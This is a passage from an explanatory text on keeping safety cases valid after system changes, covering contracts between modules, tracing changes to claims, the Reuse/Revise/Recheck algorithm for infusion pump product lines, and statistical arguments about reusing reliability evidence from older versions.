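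A rely/guarantee contract describes such a link. It states what a component promises, provided that stated conditions on its surroundings hold. Fenn and colleagues, writing for the Industrial Avionics Working Group, the British consortium that wanted recertification to cost less, call the conditions dependencies. Suppose component 1 guarantees *G*₁ if dependency *D*₁ holds, and component 2 guarantees *G*₂ if *D*₂ and *D*₃ hold. If *G*₁ is enough to ensure *D*₂, the contracts chain together:

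*D*₁ ⊃ *G*₁, *G*₁ ⊃ *D*₂ and *D*₂ ∧ *D*₃ ⊃ *G*₂, so *D*₁ ∧ *D*₃ ⊃ *G*₂

If a new version of component 1 guarantees at least as much as the old one and relies on nothing more, the argument for component 2 still holds and nobody has to reread it. If the new version guarantees less, the contract shows that component 2 needs checking.

Most modules contain no claim about safety. A supplier can guarantee that a component delivers a certain signal without knowing what aircraft it will go into, and the company that assembles the aircraft uses those guarantees to argue that the aircraft is safe.

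### A contract for the ignition switch

GM's ignition switch makes a good exercise. The contract below is an illustration written with hindsight, not something GM had.

| Part | Guarantees | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Airbag logic | The airbags are ready whenever the car is moving | If the key is in "accessory", the car is not moving |
| Ignition switch | The key leaves "run" only when the driver turns it | The twisting force from the key ring stays below what the switch can resist |

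The next task is to check whether the switch's guarantee is enough for the airbag logic. It isn't quite enough, because a driver could deliberately turn the key while the car is moving. This step of the argument therefore needs a side-claim, "drivers never turn the key out of 'run' while moving", and someone has to decide whether to believe it.

We can check the switch's own condition with arithmetic. Suppose the key ring weighs 200 grams and hangs so that its weight acts 3 centimetres from the axis of the lock. At rest, its torque is 0.2 × 9.81 × 0.03 ≈ 0.059 newton-metres, or 5.9 newton-centimetres. A bump that doubles the load raises the torque to 11.8. The old switch, which McSwain Engineering measured as giving way at 9.24, would slip, but the replacement, which gives way at 17.57, would hold. A jolt of three times gravity raises the torque to 17.7, slightly more than even the replacement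 can resist, and a crash can be much more violent.

With these invented figures, the switch can't meet its guarantee in a crash, which is when the airbags depend on it. The engineers could try to limit the weight of key rings, or they could make the airbag logic rely on the car's speed instead of the key. Measuring the switch against its own specification would not have shown them that they had this choice to make.

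The contract would also have stayed on file for anyone who later wanted to change the switch.

### What the avionics consortium found

With funding from the UK Ministry of Defence, the consortium built a modular safety case for the software of an aircraft's mission computer while the aircraft project wrote its conventional case as usual. This kept the risk to the project small and gave the consortium a full-scale example.

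The consortium found linking the modules harder than it expected. Its first method let one module refer directly to a claim in another, but then a change to the supporting module forced a change in the module that referred to it, which the consortium wanted to avoid. Putting a contract between the two solved this, because only the contract had to change. Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues report in *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts* that the contracts then caused trouble. The original proposal was to write them as tables, which had no place to explain *why* one module's claim supported another's. The consortium proposed instead to draw each contract as a small GSN argument, with its own reasoning and justification.

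Context was a worse problem, and the consortium didn't solve it. In a simplified example, an application module needs the computer to prevent unwanted communication between programs, and the architecture module has a claim about partitioning that seems to provide this. But a note lower down in the architecture module restricts the argument to partitions *p* and *q*. Someone who matched only the two claims would extend the guarantee to partitions it doesn't cover. Fenn and colleagues therefore want the contract to include all the relevant context from both sides. They add that contexts written by independent teams will practically never match word for word, so somebody has to argue that they are compatible, which can be extremely complex.

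The trial showed that a modular case is feasible for this kind of computer, but it did not show that changes become cheaper. The engineers worked out the dependencies by hand from an existing design. Fenn and colleagues considered this adequate for the level of assurance they needed, but say a higher-risk system would need a more formal way to identify dependencies.

They expect modules to be worthwhile mainly in large systems whose owners can predict the likely changes, since engineers place the module boundaries to contain those changes. The predictions have to cover new demands from customers and regulators, as well as hardware and tools becoming obsolete. For a small system, the possible saving may not justify the extra analysis at the start.

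In *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat applied a later version of the consortium's process to a fuel gauge in Scania trucks. A truck that runs out of fuel without warning can stop in a dangerous place and lose its power steering and brakes. One module covered the software that estimates the fuel level, and another the software that turns on a warning lamp when the tank is less than 7% full. The lamp software's contract had four dependencies, including that the estimate arrives and that the estimator is configured correctly.

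Jaradat and colleagues considered adding a new display of the distance left to drive. To make room for it, the engineers would merge the warning software into the estimator, removing the boundary between the two modules. The change would affect the entire warning module, two requirements, part of the integration argument and two items of test evidence. The contracts helped to keep this list short. But the boundary didn't contain the change, even though Jaradat and colleagues had picked it in advance.

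### What the structure costs and what it can miss

All of this makes safety cases longer, because every side-claim needs its own evidence or an admission that there is none, every defeater needs an answer, and every contract needs a justification. The cases are already long. Jaradat and colleagues mention a preliminary one of about 200 pages, for a system that tracks aircraft on the ground at airports. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that rigour still makes a case easier to write and assess, because the issues people used to argue about informally are now explicit. They are careful to call the assessment straightforward rather than easy, meaning that it is clear what one has to do.

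Few practitioners have tested that reply. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It cites a study in which at most two of 19 practitioners identified Assurance 2.0 as a method for gaining confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) records difficulties that include knowing when to stop looking for defeaters and reassessing confidence after the argument changes. Indefeasibility gives a stopping rule in principle, but somebody still has to judge that no credible doubt is left.

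That judgement needs an expert, and so do most side-claims. A clerk or a computer can check that the case contains the sentence "all credible hazards have been identified", but only someone who knows infusion pumps can say whether it is true, and that person has to think about it again after a change. The structure shows the expert which claim to reconsider, so they don't have to search for it.

Another weakness of contracts is that they list only the dependencies somebody noticed. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, observes that researchers had discussed the usefulness of safety contracts but had paid little attention to how to derive them. In the truck example, neither of the two contracts that Jaradat and colleagues write out specifies how accurate the fuel estimate must be, though a separate safety requirement limits the gauge's error to 5%. (They worked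 with only a subset of the requirements, so a full set of contracts might have included the accuracy limit.) The ignition contract also has a gap, because a stiffer switch satisfies it but might be too stiff for a driver with weak hands.

The Ariane 5 rocket crashed about forty seconds after take-off in 1996 because its guidance software, reused from Ariane 4, tried to fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit space. A written contract saying that the software works provided the number fits into 16 bits would have given the Ariane 5 team something to check. But by Jaradat and colleagues' account, the developers seem to have concentrated on more complex parts and assumed that code which had worked on the old rocket would suit the new one, and people who assume that are unlikely to write such a contract.

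A modular case therefore always needs one more side-claim that the parts affect each other only in the ways the contracts list. How well engineers can support this claim depends on the design. The mission computer had functions that let programs communicate only through predefined mechanisms, so evidence about those functions supported the claim for every program at once. Nothing comparable separates a key ring from an ignition switch, or a pump's motor from the battery it shares with the alarm.

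## Tracing a change to the claims it affects

It is rarely obvious which claims a change affects. The change might be an edit to a source file, a supplier's decision to stop making a chip, or train drivers getting into the habit of cancelling a warning buzzer. To repair the safety case, engineers have to find the claims that relied on what changed. For this they need trace links, which are recorded connections between a claim and the design elements, requirements, assumptions and test results it depends on.

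### What to link to what

Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divide a safety case into requirements, evidence, argument and context. The argument explains how the evidence meets the requirements, and all three hold only in the stated context, such as the limits within which an aircraft may fly. A GSN diagram already records many of these connections, because its lines join each claim to its support and its context. Other links lead out of the diagram, to things that other people change. For the infusion pump they might include these:

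| From | To | A change that the link would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that the pump never exceeds the set dose rate | The dosing software and the motor | A programmer rewrites the dosing routine |
| The top claim | The regulations it has to satisfy | The regulator adds a requirement after an accident |
| The assumption that nurses respond to the alarm | Incident reports from hospitals | Nurses start silencing the alarm |
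| The report of dosing tests | The exact versions tested | The factory fits a different motor |
| The fault tree for overdose | The failure rates used in it | Returned pumps show that a valve sticks more often than expected |

The link to a version works only if different versions have different names, which GM's two ignition switches did not.

The link in the last row is easy to forget. A fault tree is a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a hazard, and its numbers usually come from a separate list of the ways each component can fail. Kelly and McDermid warn that a GSN diagram doesn't show links between pieces of evidence. An engineer who updates the list has to realise that the fault tree is also out of date before the GSN diagram can help.

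The assumption about nurses needs a different kind of link, because it can become false without any change to the product. Kelly and McDermid's example is a warning buzzer in British trains. The original safety argument assumes, perhaps without mentioning it, that drivers will heed the buzzer. If it sounds more often than necessary, drivers may learn to cancel it instinctively and carry on. Nobody edits a file when this happens, so the assumption needs to be linked to something people monitor, such as in-service data.

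### How engineers trace changes in practice

The best figures on everyday practice come from *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016). The survey collected 97 valid responses between November 2013 and January 2014 from people who had worked out the effects of changes on safety evidence. They came from 28 countries and 16 fields, most often aerospace. One question was how much tools helped them when a given kind of material changed. The answer "fully manual" meant, for example, reading documents and asking colleagues.

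| What changed | Fully manual | A tool suggested or determined what was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 32% | 52% |
| Requirements | 40% | 26% |
| Safety analyses | 41% | 36% |
| Safety cases | 56% | 16% |
| Assumptions and operating conditions | 68% | 11% |

(The remaining respondents had limited help, such as a search function.)

Tools were therefore scarcest for assumptions, where a change is also hardest to notice. The respondents named 98 tools, but these included Word and Excel, and half said that tool support was insufficient in most or all of their projects. Missing links were a problem equally often for 37% of respondents, and overly detailed links for only about 16%. One respondent described links with no explanation, so nobody could tell whether a change had undermined the reason for them.

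Experience didn't seem to help much, since its correlations with how often respondents met each difficulty were weak (−0.1 to −0.32). This is a reason to doubt that the "safety gurus" Cassano and colleagues complain about can make up for poor records, but a mild one, because the survey measured how often people reported trouble, not how often they missed something.

The answers about safety cases are the most worrying. About 29% of respondents said that changes had affected safety cases in few projects or none, though a safety case refers to almost everything else. De la Vara and colleagues also found no strong correlation between how often changes to other material triggered an analysis and how often safety cases were affected. They suggest some innocent explanations, such as that a team may make most of its changes before it writes the case, but they also suspect that many practitioners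 don't manage changes to safety cases adequately. Both may be true, since a case written late is affected by few changes and is also the kind that people are least used to updating.

The respondents were volunteers, recruited mainly through LinkedIn groups and mailing lists, and their answers are now more than a decade old. But other evidence is consistent with their answers. Cârlan and colleagues found mostly manual updating in the literature up to 2020. De la Vara and colleagues cite interviews in which software engineers complained of inadequate links, too little time and a dependence on experienced people. They also cite an analysis led by Borg of over 10,000 impact reports from a power and automation company, where changes to source code had also involved requirements, design specifications and test cases. A tool that traces only from code to code would therefore have covered only part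 of the work.

### What a missing link costs

De la Vara and colleagues say that a safety case typically contains hundreds of references to other material. Suppose a case has 300 dependencies, and each has a 2% chance of being absent from the records, so that about six are missing. If a change touches 20 of the dependencies, the chance that at least one of them is missing is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

After ten changes that each touch a different 20, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%. If the team works much harder and cuts the 2% to 0.2%, the chance is still about 33%.

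Researchers have tried using machine learning and natural language processing to find the affected parts of a case, and the same arithmetic applies to these methods. A team that relied on such a program alone would be in the position just described, even if the program found 98% of the dependencies.

An unnecessary link does less harm than a missing one. If excessive linking produces 30 false alarms per change, and an engineer needs 15 minutes to dismiss each one, that is seven and a half hours of work. Returning about 4,000 Airbus A320s to their old software, at three hours of labour each, takes about 12,000 hours. Nobody has shown that a missing link in a safety case caused the fault in the newer software, but the figure gives an idea of how much work an unexpected effect can create when it is found in service. It therefore makes sense to flag too much and let people dismiss what doesn't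 matter.

### Damage and recovery

Kelly and McDermid's procedure does this. It has a damage phase, in which engineers work out what a change may have broken, and a recovery phase, in which they repair it. (The text mentions six steps, but Kelly and McDermid number only five.)

Damage:

1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case.
2. Find the requirement, evidence or context in the diagram that the challenge concerns, and put a cross on it.
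3. Follow the lines of the diagram to find what else may be damaged.

Recovery:

4. Decide what to do. The team might weaken a requirement, restrict the context, find more evidence or change the design.
5. Repair the argument, starting from the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

Step 3 has definite rules. A challenge to a claim or a piece of evidence casts doubt on whatever that item supports, whatever supports it, and its fit with its context. A challenge to a piece of context casts doubt on every claim stated in that context and on everything below those claims, because everything below them inherits the context. For instance, if the manufacturer wants to sell the pump for use in ambulances, the context "on a hospital ward" is marked with the cross. That context belongs to the top claim, so the whole case is then in doubt.

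The rules identify only potential damage, so a safety engineer goes through the marked items and decides which ones need attention. Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down the reason for every decision that an item is unaffected. Outsiders can then check those reasons, as Cassano and colleagues want.

Kelly and McDermid work through an example about a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. In the safety case, the claim that the computer always responds in less than 5 seconds rests mainly on two pieces of evidence. An analysis of the program code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing was 2.4 seconds. After the case has been accepted, someone discovers a flaw in the tool used for the analysis.

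The cross goes on the analysis results. This casts doubt on the claim that the worst case is 2.7 seconds, and potentially on the 5-second claim above it. But the tests still support the 5-second claim, with 2.6 seconds to spare. The engineers could accept a weaker argument, wait and fix the problem along with other changes, or replace the analysis with something else. Since only the tool was faulty, the best option is probably to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool.

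Before doing so, they go back to step 2 and check whether the repair could damage anything else. They find nothing, but they notice that the analysis assumes a certain time for each processor instruction, so the new analysis must preserve that assumption. If the new analysis gives 2.9 seconds, the engineers change the 2.7 in the damaged claim to 2.9 and leave the 5-second claim as it was.

The case withstands this well because it has a safety margin, which Kelly and McDermid compare to a car's crumple zone, and two different kinds of evidence. However, relying on the tests alone for long would be wrong, because they time only the runs that somebody tried, which may not include the slowest possible run.

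Kelly and McDermid had a software tool that followed the lines and marked the items, and they considered such a tool vital for all but trivial examples. They left the engineer to judge each marked item.

### Taking the links from a design model

Logan Murphy and colleagues at the University of Toronto automate part of that judgement in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*. Most of their claims have the form ⟨*M*, *P*⟩, where *M* is a model of the system and *P* is a property the model should have. A model might consist of the states a pump can be in, such as "infusing" or "alarm", and the possible transitions between them. Because each claim names its model, software can find every claim about a model that has changed, and nobody has to maintain separate links between claims and models.

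The model can also supply the list of things to make claims about. An engineer writes a query that searches the model for the alarm states, and the software creates a claim for each one. After a change, the software runs the query again and compares the new list with the old.

Argument steps come from templates. A template specifies the kind of claim it supports, a rule for generating the subclaims, and a condition under which the subclaims together imply the claim. For the template that goes through alarm states one by one, the condition is that the list contains exactly the states the claim is about. Someone proves once that the template works, and every step built from it is then deductive as long as the condition holds. Bloomfield and Rushby also want deductive steps, but here a proof rather than a reviewer's judgement shows that the subclaims are enough.

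Murphy and colleagues call a case *supported* if every step is deductive in this way and every piece of evidence is adequate for its claim. People may still have to judge whether the evidence is adequate. After a change, the question is whether the case is still supported.

### Reuse, Revise and Recheck

The algorithm answers by giving each claim, step and piece of evidence one of three values:

- *Reuse*: it still holds up after the change.
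- *Revise*: it no longer does.
- *Recheck*: the algorithm can't tell.

An earlier method by Kokaly and colleagues used the same three labels but followed links regardless of what the claims meant, so it could raise false alarms.

The algorithm goes through the case twice. On the way down from the top claim, it replaces the old model with the new one wherever a claim mentions it, and examines each argument step:

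- If the step does not come from a template, the step and everything below it get Recheck.
- If it comes from a template and the model in its parent claim has not changed, the step gets Reuse.
- If that model has changed, the algorithm looks for a new input that satisfies the template's condition. If it finds none, the step and everything below it get Recheck.
- If it finds one, it generates the subclaims again and compares them with the old ones. It drops any old subclaims that are no longer needed. If a new subclaim is missing from the case, the step gets Revise, and otherwise it gets Reuse.

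The algorithm makes an exception for steps that only bring in the result of an analysis. A common analysis is model checking, in which a program examines every possible run of the model for violations of a property. For these steps, the algorithm updates the claims to mention the new model but doesn't rerun the analysis, because there may be a way to find out with less computation whether the old result still holds. Murphy and colleagues point to a comparison of the old and new models that needs computation proportional to the size of the model, whereas the computation for model checking also grows exponentially with the length of the property. The algorithm always repeats a query whose results are used in further argument, since otherwise it couldn't discover new states.

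On the way back up, the algorithm starts with the evidence. If a claim doesn't depend on a changed model, its evidence gets Reuse. If it does, and there is a way to compare the models or repeat the check, the evidence gets whatever value that produces. Otherwise it gets Recheck. Each claim higher up then takes the worst value among its subclaims and the step that joins them:

*v*(claim) = min{*v*(step), *v*(subclaim 1), …, *v*(subclaim *n*)}, where Revise < Recheck < Reuse

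Revise ranks below Recheck because one certain gap leaves a claim unsupported, however the open questions are answered. A claim that has lost all its subclaims also gets Revise.

### A new alarm state

Suppose a model has three alarm states, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and the top claim is that every alarm eventually leads to a safe state. The first step of the argument replaces "every alarm" with the results of a query. This step needs subclaims that the query describes alarm states correctly, that the query software works, and that every state found eventually leads to a safe state. The second step splits the last subclaim into one claim per alarm, and a model checker provides evidence for each. Now an engineer adds a fourth alarm, *a*₄.

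| Part of the case | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Step from the top claim to the query | Reuse | The query now finds four states, but the step needs the same three subclaims as before |
| Step that lists the alarms | Revise | It needs four subclaims and has three |
| Claims about *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ | Reuse | A comparison of the models shows that the old model-checking results still hold |
| Claims about the query and its software | Reuse | The algorithm treats them as unaffected |
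| Claim that every state found leads to safety | Revise | Worst value below it |
| Top claim | Revise | Worst value below it |

The team has to add a claim about *a*₄ and find evidence for it. It can leave the other three alarms alone.

Without a way to compare the models, the claims about the three old alarms would have got Recheck. The top claim would still have got Revise, so someone who looked only at the top would have missed the difference. Once the team had dealt with *a*₄, the top claim would have changed to Recheck, and the team would have found three results still to check. It is therefore worth reading the values at the bottom before planning the work.

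Murphy and colleagues prove what the top claim's value implies if the case was supported before the change. If the value is Reuse, the case that remains after the algorithm drops the subclaims no longer needed is supported. If it is Revise, the remaining case is not supported, and if it is Recheck, the case may or may not be supported. The proof is by induction on the height of the argument. The values are correct for the evidence at the bottom, and the minimum rule keeps them correct at each level above.

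Kelly and McDermid's rules mark the claims an engineer should check, but the engineer decides whether each one survives. Here the algorithm can make that decision, and the theorem guarantees that it is correct. Someone must first build the model, write precise claims about it and prove the templates. The theorem concerns whether the claim is supported, so Revise means that the argument has a gap, though the pump may still be safe.

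### A family of infusion pumps

Murphy and colleagues extend the algorithm to product families, whose versions have different optional features. The extended algorithm analyses all the versions in one run. It gives each part of the case a list of which versions fall under Reuse, Revise and Recheck, rather than a single value. They prove that each version gets the same result as it would from running the original algorithm on that version alone.

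They tried this on a family of infusion pumps, adapted from an existing model. The top claim was that a pump stops giving the drug immediately after an alarm. They then added a feature that let users program the rate and total volume of an infusion, with a new alarm for unsafe rates, and gave pumps with a visual display a history of past infusions. Together, these changes added 41 transitions and eight states, including the new alarm, and raised the number of valid feature combinations from 20 to 25.

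The algorithm sorted the pumps into three groups:

- Existing combinations without a display got Reuse.
- Existing combinations with a display got Recheck, because the model checker had no way to compare the old and new models. The algorithm traced the doubt to the model-checking results, and the rest of the argument for these pumps survived.
- Combinations with the new programming feature got Revise, because the case had no argument about the new alarm.

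A manufacturer could use such a result to release an update for some versions while it checks the others. But the pumps marked Reuse were exactly the ones that neither change had touched, so a theorem was hardly needed to justify keeping their safety case unchanged. The result for pumps with a display is more useful, because the algorithm narrowed the work to particular pieces of evidence. Whether to repeat the model checking or salvage the old proofs is a separate problem.

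The study shows that the method can work, but not how much time it saves or how it compares with careful engineers. Murphy and colleagues built the case themselves to demonstrate the method, and it covers only part of what a real pump would need. Their tool also uses procedures written for individual templates instead of the general procedure. They want to repeat the evaluation with engineers in industry, whose assurance work may be harder to formalise.

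### What the algorithm can't see

Much of a normal safety case does not come from templates. For example, a person would probably write the top step of the infusion pump's case by hand. The algorithm would mark that step and everything below it Recheck, even if the change had touched nothing there, so one hand-written step at the top makes the result useless for the whole case. Engineers could avoid this by reviewing the top step themselves and running the algorithm separately on each branch below it.

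Murphy and colleagues also assume that claims that don't mention a model never need reconsidering after a change. This is reasonable for mathematical facts, but the assumption also covers claims such as "the model checker is correct". Kelly and McDermid's reactor example began with the discovery of a flaw in an analysis tool. The algorithm can't account for such a discovery, because no model of the reactor has changed. It would also miss the fact that train drivers had stopped listening to the buzzer. A team that uses the algorithm still needs something like Kelly and McDermid's first step, in which people watch for challenges from outside the design.

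A less obvious weak point is the claim that the query describes alarm states correctly. The worked example marks this claim Reuse, although by the formal definition it is a claim about the model, and the model has changed. Suppose the query looks for states with "alarm" in their names, and an engineer calls the new state "warning". The query finds the same three states, so no subclaim appears to be missing, and the top claim can get Reuse even though nobody has checked what happens after the warning. This doesn't contradict the theorem. The case is no longer supported once the query misses a state, and the algorithm reached its answer by assuming the query was still right. Someone has to recheck the claim about the query whenever the model gains a state.

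A hazard missing from the model is even harder to catch. If the manufacturer adds the wireless link and models it only as another way for a nurse to set the dose, the model has no state in which an outsider sets the dose. Every claim about alarms could correctly be marked Reuse, even though the assumption about credible hazards is now false. To notice this, someone has to think about who else might use the link.

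## Deciding whether evidence from the old version still counts

Once a team has traced a change to the claims it affects, it has to decide how much the old evidence for those claims still counts. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a safety case that relies on random tests, with a test oracle that decides whether each outcome is correct. The evidence that the oracle is sound is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed slightly since then, that validation, however extensive it was, is no evidence of how the oracle handles the changed requirements.

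### Evidence that would look the same either way

An assessor who asks how probable the claim is, given the evidence, may get a high answer only because they already believed the claim. Someone who was 95% sure that the oracle was sound will still be 95% sure after reading a validation report that would have been just as likely if the oracle were unsound.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore prefer to compare how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. One way to do this is the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure:

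(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*))

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true, and ¬*c* means *c* is false. The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

Suppose the requirements haven't changed. A sound oracle would probably have done well in the validation (0.9) and an unsound one probably wouldn't have (0.1), so the measure is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. Now suppose the oracle could only be wrong about a requirement new in this version. The validation didn't test that requirement, so an unsound oracle would have done just as well, and the measure is (0.9 − 0.9)/(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.

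The team doesn't have to throw the validation report away, though, because it can split the claim in two. If the engineers can show that the oracle handles the unchanged requirements separately from the rest, the report may still be good evidence that the oracle judges them correctly, and the team needs new evidence only for the rest. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting real numbers into the formula, but the question behind it is still useful without them. The team can ask whether it would have this same evidence if the claim were false of the new version.

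### How many failure-free tests it takes

When the evidence is a long run of tests, we can calculate how much it supports. Take a system that acts only on demand, such as one that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and let *p* be the probability that it fails on a random demand. If the demands are independent, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. We want a system with *p* = 0.001 or worse to have at most a 1% chance of passing:

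0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

A run of 4,603 failure-free demands gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. According to Bishop and Povyakalo's *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (2020), engineers tested the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, with 5,000 simulated demands to support this claim.

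They also list the conditions that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets for such a calculation. The tests must be independent and resemble the demands of real operation, and the testers must notice every failure. The last condition depends on the oracle, since 4,603 passes mean little if the oracle is unsound.

It is easy to assume that test outcomes are independent without checking. If every outcome repeated the one before, 4,603 successes would be no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), they add that an assessor who starts with too little confidence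 in a system may eventually lose confidence as successes accumulate. This can happen because a very long run of successes also fits an unreliable system whose outcomes are strongly correlated.

If the system fails during the test and the engineers fix the fault, they have a new version. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that simply running the whole test again can be too lenient. Restarting looks cautious because it gives the software no credit for the demands it handled before the failure, but it also ignores the failure itself. In their model, if the software fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version needs 5,635 further failure-free demands. The next test is shorter than the original only if the failure comes after demand 2,033.

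A team that keeps restarting the same test will eventually pass by luck. A system with *p* = 0.001 has about a 1% chance of passing each time, so it has about an even chance of passing at least once in 69 attempts, even if nobody improves it. Littlewood and Wright assume that a repair never adds a new fault, so their longer tests may still be too short.

### Failures too rare to test for

The reactor's designers could accept a modest target of one failure in 1,000 demands because the plant had other lines of defence. Aviation targets are far stricter, and the best known is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. That target officially excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, think it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify other risks.

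They calculate what testing could show. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, *t*₀ hours without a failure give a probability of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

that it will run for another *t* hours without one. Setting *t* equal to *t*₀ gives one half. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours in the future, one must already have seen a billion, which is about 114,000 years.

Running many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. A single copy that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years. Butler and Finelli also tried extrapolating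 from the way a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. For six experimental programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed to meet the target would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Systems that seldom have to act and that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.14 million years shrink to 16 days. Reactor protection systems are closer to this case, while a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, yet recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

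Updates make it even harder to show that software is safe from its operating record. If each of the roughly 11,300 aircraft in the A320 family flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would need about 30 years to collect a billion hours, and no version of the flight control software is likely to stay unchanged for that long. If every update reset the count to zero, the version in service would never have enough hours. One response is to prove the software correct instead of testing it. Another, which takes less work, is to argue that the old version's hours still count.

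### Borrowing from the old version's record

Mechanical engineers often build trust in a product by strengthening the weakest part of a proven design, leaving the product in service long enough to collect statistics, and repeating the process. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this method transfers to complex software. They cite evidence that in some large systems a fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good, and point out that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit.

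Evidence from the old system still seems to have some value. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) work out how much when one software-based system is replaced with another that is "thought to be better". They use conservative Bayesian inference, starting from the assessor's confidence that the new system is "no worse", meaning that its probability of failure on demand is no higher than the old system's.

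Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over every failure probability the system might have, and updates it with test results. Few assessors can justify a full prior. In the conservative version, the assessor makes only the few statements about the prior that they can defend, then takes the worst result given by any prior compatible with those statements.

For example, let the assessor be 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Both beliefs are true together with a probability of at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. In the worst case, the new system fails once in 1,000 demands if both are true, and on every demand otherwise:

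0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11

That figure is useless, but even a few successful tests rule out a system that always fails. The middle column below gives the results of Littlewood and colleagues. For comparison, the last column shows the average failure probability if we ignore the old system and start by treating every failure probability as equally likely. After *n* successes, that average is 1/(*n* + 2).

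| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability, using the old record | Expected failure probability, ignoring the old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.00100 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00010 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the last column depends on one particular starting belief, while the middle column allows for many. Still, it suggests that the old record is most valuable when there are few new tests, and the advantage is gone by 1,000 tests.

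The middle column never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor has claimed only that the old system is better than 0.001 and that the new one is no worse. Both claims would be true if the two systems were right at that limit. A lower figure requires a stronger claim about the old system. For example, if the assessor gives a 50% chance that the old system has no faults, 10,000 failure-free tests reduce the worst case to 0.000037.

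Littlewood and colleagues show that if an assessor has a full distribution for the old system, using it as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. In one of their examples, the worst case after 100,000 failure-free demands is 0.000026, while this shortcut gives about 0.000009. The shortcut is optimistic because a terrible system soon fails a test, so the assessor can rule it out, whereas a new version that has improved from terrible to merely poor can survive testing for much longer.

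Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be for another. An assessor therefore cannot find the most cautious prior once and use it for every claim.

The method assumes that the new system does the same job in the same surroundings, and that its tests are representative and independent. Most importantly, it needs a number for how strongly we believe the new system is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues don't know of anyone who has expressed that belief as a number in practice, and they chose the numbers in their own examples arbitrarily. Regulators do ask for the judgement informally, as in the FDA's "substantially equivalent" and the French railway law requiring that a change leave safety "at least equivalent". But even an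 obvious improvement may not meet this standard. A new component can be more reliable than the old one according to its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable, if the specification doesn't match what the system needs.

A team could try to estimate the chance that an update does no harm from its track record. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for development methods that works equally well for updates. After *n* successes in *n* attempts, someone who started with no opinion should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten good updates in a row give a probability of only 11/12, or about 92%. It takes 18 to reach 95% and 98 to reach 99%. These figures assume that the next update resembles the earlier ones and that the team knows the earlier ones did no harm.

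### How doubt adds up over many updates

Suppose a team is 99% sure that the original version meets its target of less than one failure in 1,000 demands, and 95% sure that the first update is no worse. If the update misses the target, at least one of these beliefs must be false. The team's doubt that the update meets the target is therefore at most 1% + 5% = 6%. This limit holds whether or not the two doubts are related.

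If the team makes ten such updates, each time 95% sure that the new version is no worse than the one before, the limit becomes

1% + 10 × 5% = 51%

The doubt can be at most 51%. If all eleven judgements are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 41%. A version can also be slightly worse than its predecessor and still meet the target. But even though no single update looked alarming, a team with only these eleven judgements can't guarantee more than 49% confidence in the version it is now selling.

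To keep the total doubt for ten updates within 10%, the doubt about each one can be no more than 0.9%. By the track-record formula, that takes about 110 good updates in a row. Even much smaller doubts would matter for a product with an ancestry as long as DePuy's hip implant's.

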